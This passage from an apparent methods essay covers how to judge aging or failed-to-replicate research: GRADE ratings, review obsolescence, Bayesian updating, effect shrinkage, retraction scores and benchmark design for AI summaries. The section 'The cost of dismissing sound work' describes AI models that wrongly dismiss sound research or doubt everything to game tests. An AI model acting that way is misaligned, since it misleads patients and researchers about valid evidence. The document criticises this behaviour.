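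Randomized trials start at high certainty and other studies start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws in design or conduct. In the one trial behind a conclusion about back surgery, surgeons who knew which patients had had the operation judged the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree widely and nobody can explain why.
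- Indirectness: the studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- Imprecision: there are so few participants or events that the true effect could be very different from the estimate.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results are probably missing. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, advise suspicion when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry.

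Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for studies without randomization, if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

A study's age alone is not a reason to lower its rating. A well-run trial from 1985 starts at the same level as one from 2025. Age can matter indirectly, though. For example, an old trial may have compared a drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use, which makes its evidence less directly applicable to current practice.

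The rating also guides the wording. In a review of probiotics for children taking antibiotics, the reviewers wrote that probiotics "probably" reduce diarrhoea in under-fives, where the evidence was moderate, and "may" reduce it in older children, where the evidence was low. The estimate for older children ranged from 47% less diarrhoea to 21% more, so the effect was not statistically significant. A summary that said "probiotics don't work in older children" would be wrong, because the trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

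GRADE was designed for health care, but its questions apply to ego depletion too. A reviewer would rate the evidence for brief and long tasks separately. Certainty could be fairly high for brief tasks, where several large tests agree, but lower for long tasks, where the evidence comes mainly from one test.

Because the ratings depend on judgment, Cochrane prefers that two people make them independently. Giving a model the criteria in its prompt may not be enough. DeepSeek V3 became less accurate when its prompt told it to grade the evidence.

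### How quickly reviews go out of date

A rating describes the evidence available when the reviewers last searched for studies. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 well-regarded medical reviews and looked for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect, or new information that would affect doctors' decisions. Half of the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years, 23% had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published.

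These figures roughly fit a constant rate of ageing, like radioactive decay. If *h* is the time by which half of reviews have a signal, the share without one after *t* years is

share still current = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* at 5.5 years, the formula predicts signals for 12% of reviews after one year and 22% after two, while the study found 15% and 23%.

Reviews on heart disease acquired signals 2.7 times as fast as the others, though the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 1.4 to 5.3. If other reviews have an *h* of 5.5 years, a ratio of 2.7 gives heart reviews an *h* of about two. After five years, 53% of the other reviews would still be current but only 18% of the heart reviews. A five-year-old review therefore deserves more suspicion in a fast-moving field than in one where few people run new trials.

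Other research suggests that conclusions change less often. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared Cochrane reviews from 1998 with their 2002 versions and found a changed conclusion in 23 of the 254 updated reviews (9%). *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) found a change in 8 of 204 updated reviews from 2010 (4%).

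The lower figures are consistent with the 2007 study because new evidence can trigger a signal without changing a review's conclusion. For example, an effect can shrink by half while the reviewers still recommend the treatment. Many updates also found no new studies. In French and colleagues' data, all 23 changed conclusions came from the 137 reviews that had added studies, a rate of 17% among those reviews.

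An old review should therefore be checked against newer studies, but its age is a poor reason to ignore it. If a tool discarded every medical review at the age of two, 77 of every 100 it discarded would have no signal. The amount of new evidence is a better guide than age. French and colleagues found that new studies had narrowed the confidence interval to 56% of its earlier width on average when a review's conclusion changed, compared with 85% when it stayed the same.

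A summary should also date a review by its last search instead of its publication. Only 4% of the reviews in the 2007 study had a signal within a year of the search, compared with 15% within a year of publication.

### How far a failed replication should lower belief

Suppose the new evidence is a single failed replication. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change a reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of failure if the claim is true ÷ chance of failure if it is false)

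A claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1. If a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, it fails 10% of the time when the claim is true. It fails 97.5% of the time when the claim is false, because the usual test gives a false positive in 5% of cases and half of those point in the predicted direction. After a failed replication, the odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.10, so the probability that the claim is true falls to about 9%.

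| Chance of detecting a true effect | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 97% |
| 50% | 34% | 95% |
| 8% | 49% | 76% |

A replication with a 50% chance of detecting the effect is nearly as convincing as the stronger one when it succeeds, but much less convincing when it fails. Even if the replications were independent, it would take more than three such failures to lower belief as much as one failure of the stronger replication.

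The last row is plausible. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a drug that seems to cut the rate of a bad outcome by 35% in a small first trial, when the true reduction is 8%. Researchers design the next trial on the assumption of a 35% reduction, and it detects no effect. If that trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 35% reduction, it had only about an 8% chance of detecting the real one. The researchers would have needed about 27 times as many outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the real reduction. The failed trial should lower the estimated probability that the drug works only from 50% to 49%, although it is good evidence against a 35% reduction.

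The same problem affects the SCORE replications. If the median one fails, belief in an effect as large as the original should fall from 50% to under 1%, but belief in a correlation of 0.10 should fall only to about 25%. A summary should therefore specify whether a failed replication is evidence against any effect or only against one as large as the first study reported.

Initial confidence in the claim also matters. If a test with a 90% chance of detecting an effect fails to find it, someone who began at 80% should still give the claim a 29% chance, and someone who began at 20% should give it about 2.5%. People can also disagree about the chance of detection. Baumeister objected that the 2016 task was too brief to tire anyone, which would mean that the test had little chance of finding the effect. If so, its failure was weak evidence about long or demanding tasks, but not about brief ones.

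### Why published effects should shrink

Statistically significant results tend to overstate effects. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration grows as a study's chance of detecting the true effect falls. They recommend shrinking the estimate towards zero. In the simplest case,

shrunken estimate = reported estimate × τ² ÷ (τ² + *s*²)

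Here *s* is the study's standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the estimate, and τ is the typical size of true effects in the field. If the two are equal, the estimate shrinks by half. A very large study has a small *s*, so its estimate hardly changes.

Shrinking a reported effect by the right amount requires knowing how large true effects usually are. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated the size of true effects relative to the standard error, using 23,747 randomized trials from Cochrane reviews. Half of the trials had no more than a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. A result that only just reached significance typically overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.7. Their figures imply that a reader should shrink such a result by about 37%, but a result four standard errors from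 zero by only about 19%.

If a treatment has an unusually large effect, the shrunken estimate will be too low on average, whereas the reported estimate has no such bias over many repetitions of the same trial. But a reader has only one result and doesn't know the true effect. Among all the trials that produced a similar result, the shrunken estimate is closer to the true effect on average.

The formula corrects for chance and the attention people give to significant results, but not for researchers who try several analyses and report the best one. In SCORE, the median correlation fell by 60% on a second test, more than the 37% by which a barely significant trial's estimate would shrink, so a correction based on medical trials may be too small for social science. If a large replication exists, a summary should report the replication's estimate instead of adjusting the original by formula.

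### What to write in each case

A summary can follow these principles without showing any of the calculations.

| State of the finding | What the summary should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old and still supported | Cite recent evidence for the claim and the classic for its origin | "The idea dates from a 1968 paper, and later studies support it." |
| Superseded | Give the old and new conclusions with their dates | "In 2011 reviewers wanted larger trials of long-term antibiotics for children's urinary infections. By 2019 they thought the drugs may help a little." |
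| Never retested | Describe the study and state that no replication turned up | "One study of 200 people found this effect, which is probably smaller than reported." |
| Failed to replicate | Report both results, the size of the new test and any serious objection | "A 1998 experiment introduced ego depletion. A 23-laboratory test of a brief task in 2016 found almost no effect." |
| Retracted | Name the retraction and its reason, then describe the other evidence | "The journal retracted this omega-3 trial in 2008 because the data were falsified." |

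A classic paper is the right source for who proposed an idea and when, but it is misleading when a summary cites it as proof that the idea is true today. "Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control runs down with use" is accurate whatever later tests found, but the accuracy of "Self-control runs down with use", with the same reference, depends on those tests.

A model should take the reason for a retraction from the journal's notice, because Thelwall found that models' own explanations were often wrong.

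### Should a reader discount the whole field?

Most findings have no reported replication, so a summary depends heavily on the probability it initially assigns them. One option is to use the field's replication rate for every finding. If about half of tested social science papers replicate, a summary would treat each new one as 50% likely to hold up until someone repeats it. This takes little effort and avoids relying on judgments that people and models make poorly. Volunteers who studied 28 experiments closely did only slightly better than a forecaster who always answered 50%.

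A field's average replication rate doesn't show the large differences between its studies. In the pooled data on earlier prediction markets, 74% of findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the other significant findings. At those rates, in a field with 50 findings of each kind, about 37 of the stronger group and 14 of the weaker group would replicate. Dismissing all 100 in a summary would discard 51 findings that would replicate. Dismissing only the weaker group would discard 14 of those and keep 13 findings that would fail to replicate.

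It's also unclear which average to use. A study of memory in children belongs to psychology, developmental psychology and social science, and each may have a different rate. The rate also depends on the criterion for success, and changing that criterion moved SCORE's figure from 29% to 75%.

The alternative is to judge each study on its merits, as reviewers using GRADE do for a body of evidence and Vowels and Cummins do for single papers with Kurate. A careful trial then gets the credit it deserves even if most research in its field is weak.

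Even an honest, careful paper doesn't show how many other teams tested the same idea and published nothing. A reader who judges a finding by the paper alone will therefore be too confident in it. The field's replication rate is one of the few signs of how common these unpublished tests are.

The two approaches work better together, starting with the field's record and then adjusting for the study's details. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) does this with statistics alone. It estimates how large true effects are across a whole literature, then calculates the chance that each significant result would replicate. When the researchers compared these forecasts with real replications in economics, psychology and other social sciences, the forecasts matched the observed success rates almost perfectly on average. Assigning every finding the correct base rate would also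 match on average, so a more demanding test is whether the method can distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't.

Using a meta-analysis to forecast a replication's result requires accounting for the whole literature, including unpublished studies. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) corrects for missing studies by giving extra weight to the kinds of results that journals tend to leave out. Without this correction, the forecasts describe published studies instead of all the studies that researchers ran. Even with it, publication bias can distort the estimate of how much true effects vary, making the range of the forecasts unreliable.

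Van Zwet and colleagues argue that the average across tens of thousands of trials is a useful check when judging a new one, though they expect some statisticians to reject the idea that the new trial resembles so many unrelated ones. Someone with good reasons for optimism about a trial can treat the average chance of success as a minimum, and someone with reasons for pessimism can treat it as a maximum.

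A field average is a sensible default when a model has little information about a study. It should carry less weight once the model has read the methods, and very little once a large replication exists. The model should also avoid counting the same doubt twice, for example by shrinking an effect because the study was small and then dismissing the finding because small studies rarely replicate.

### The cost of dismissing sound work

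Most tests of how models handle outdated research penalize only trusting a finding too much, so a model could do well on them by doubting everything. Too much doubt is also harmful. A patient who hears that the evidence for an effective drug is "unreliable" may stop taking it, and a researcher may waste years repeating sound work.

So far, models without search seem to rarely dismiss sound research when asked whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall gave models the full texts of 34,070 sound papers and recorded 55 false claims of retraction, though many answers were missing or unusable. But developers could easily make models dismiss sound research more often while trying to stop them from trusting unsound research, for example by having them mark down every trial without preregistration, however old.

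### A score that barely notices retractions

A standard is more useful if researchers can measure whether a summary meets it. The retraction-aware score that Chauhan proposes is one attempt:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. A score of 1 is perfect. Researchers can calculate the score from public retraction data.

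The weakness of this score is that sound citations offset bad ones. A summary with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, even if those two papers are the only trials behind its main recommendation. Adding another 40 sound references would raise the score to 0.975 without correcting anything. Chauhan counts only supporting citations to discourage padding with irrelevant references, but references that are relevant and redundant still raise the score.

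Chauhan expects a system that cites broadly to score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, and suggests the score will be informative mainly on topics with many retracted papers. A summary with no citations gets a perfect 1. The outdated answer about willpower also gets a 1, because nobody retracted the 1998 experiment or the 2010 meta-analysis.

Scoring claims would be better than scoring citations. For each main claim, a grader could remove the retracted papers and check whether the remaining sources still support it at the stated strength. If two retracted papers were the sole basis for one of five main claims and the other four were still supported, the summary would score 4 out of 5, and adding citations to the other claims would not raise the score.

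### How citation weighting changes a consensus

Another way to score a summary is to compare it with the field's consensus, though that consensus depends on how someone counts. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for superconductors. Physicists have argued for decades about why they do.

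The researchers collected 179,538 papers published between 1950 and 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. GPT-5 mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine proposed mechanisms. Only 5,446 papers supported at least one. At first, Cheng and colleagues compared the mechanisms using these scores alone. They then multiplied each score by the paper's citation count and by a factor that favours newer research techniques:

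new score ∝ old score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique in years)

Under this formula, a paper with 1,000 citations that uses a 50-year-old technique counts about as much as one with 100 citations that uses a five-year-old technique. The formula uses the age of the technique rather than the paper, so a new study that uses an old technique also loses weight.

The reweighting changed the apparent consensus. For cuprates, a much-studied family of copper-based materials, support grew for an explanation based on waves in the density of electric charge. For superconductors made of a single element, the conventional explanation, in which atomic vibrations pair up the electrons, lost support. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations. But the second shift could equally indicate a flaw in the method, because the conventional explanation is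 the textbook account of these simple materials, and researchers have little reason to keep writing highly cited papers supporting it.

The formula changed two things at once, so citations alone may not have caused these shifts. Running it with each factor separately would show which mattered. Even the unweighted version depended on citations, since it started with the most-cited papers. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that criticize it.

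In a test on 50 papers, rewording the prompt or changing the model left the scores fairly stable. This is reassuring about the extraction, but a stable method can produce the same biased consensus every time. A model that writes "most physicists believe" should therefore specify what it counted, and a test shouldn't use a citation-weighted consensus as its answer key.

### A better test

A better test would use ordinary questions, such as "Does using self-control make it weaker?", that don't mention retractions or replications. It would cover all the conditions in the table above, in several fields. Half the questions would be about findings with a known problem and half about sound findings of similar age and fame, so a model couldn't do well by warning about everything.

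The answer key should describe the evidence instead of giving a one-word verdict. The claim ledger that Al Kalbani and colleagues required from their AI tools is a good template. For each claim, it lists the supporting sources, any contradicting or qualifying sources, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Two experts could write each ledger independently and accept a range of answers where they disagree. They should keep their own concerns out of the question. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, four of the ten themes came from concerns in the human-written review, which directed the tools to those concerns.

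Each model would answer every question several times under three conditions:

1. From stored knowledge, with no search.
2. With ordinary web search.
3. With all the documents in the ledger, including retraction notices and replications.

If a model fails when it has to search for the documents but succeeds when given them, it probably couldn't find the evidence. If it still fails when given the documents, it either misread them or gave them the wrong weight.

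Graders would report four results separately, because a single average could hide a serious weakness as the retraction-aware score does:

- Did the summary include the studies that decide the question?
- Did it describe their status correctly, counting missed problems and false alarms?
- Was the wording stronger or weaker than the ledger allows?
- Were the model's probabilities calibrated, and did they separate good findings from bad?

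Answering the last question requires findings whose replications are under way but not yet public, so that the model has to forecast the outcome, not recall it. The model's Brier scores should appear next to those of three simple baselines: always answering 50%, always giving the field's replication rate, and using only the original p-value. Human experts given the same documents and a fixed amount of time would provide a fourth comparison.

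A reasonable minimum for the test would be about 100 questions for each condition. If a model handled 16 of 20 retracted papers correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100 correct, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

The answer key will go out of date too. At the rate found in 2007, about one in eight medical entries would need rechecking after a year, and more in fields such as heart disease. Each ledger should give the date of its last search, and someone should repeat the searches before each new round of testing.
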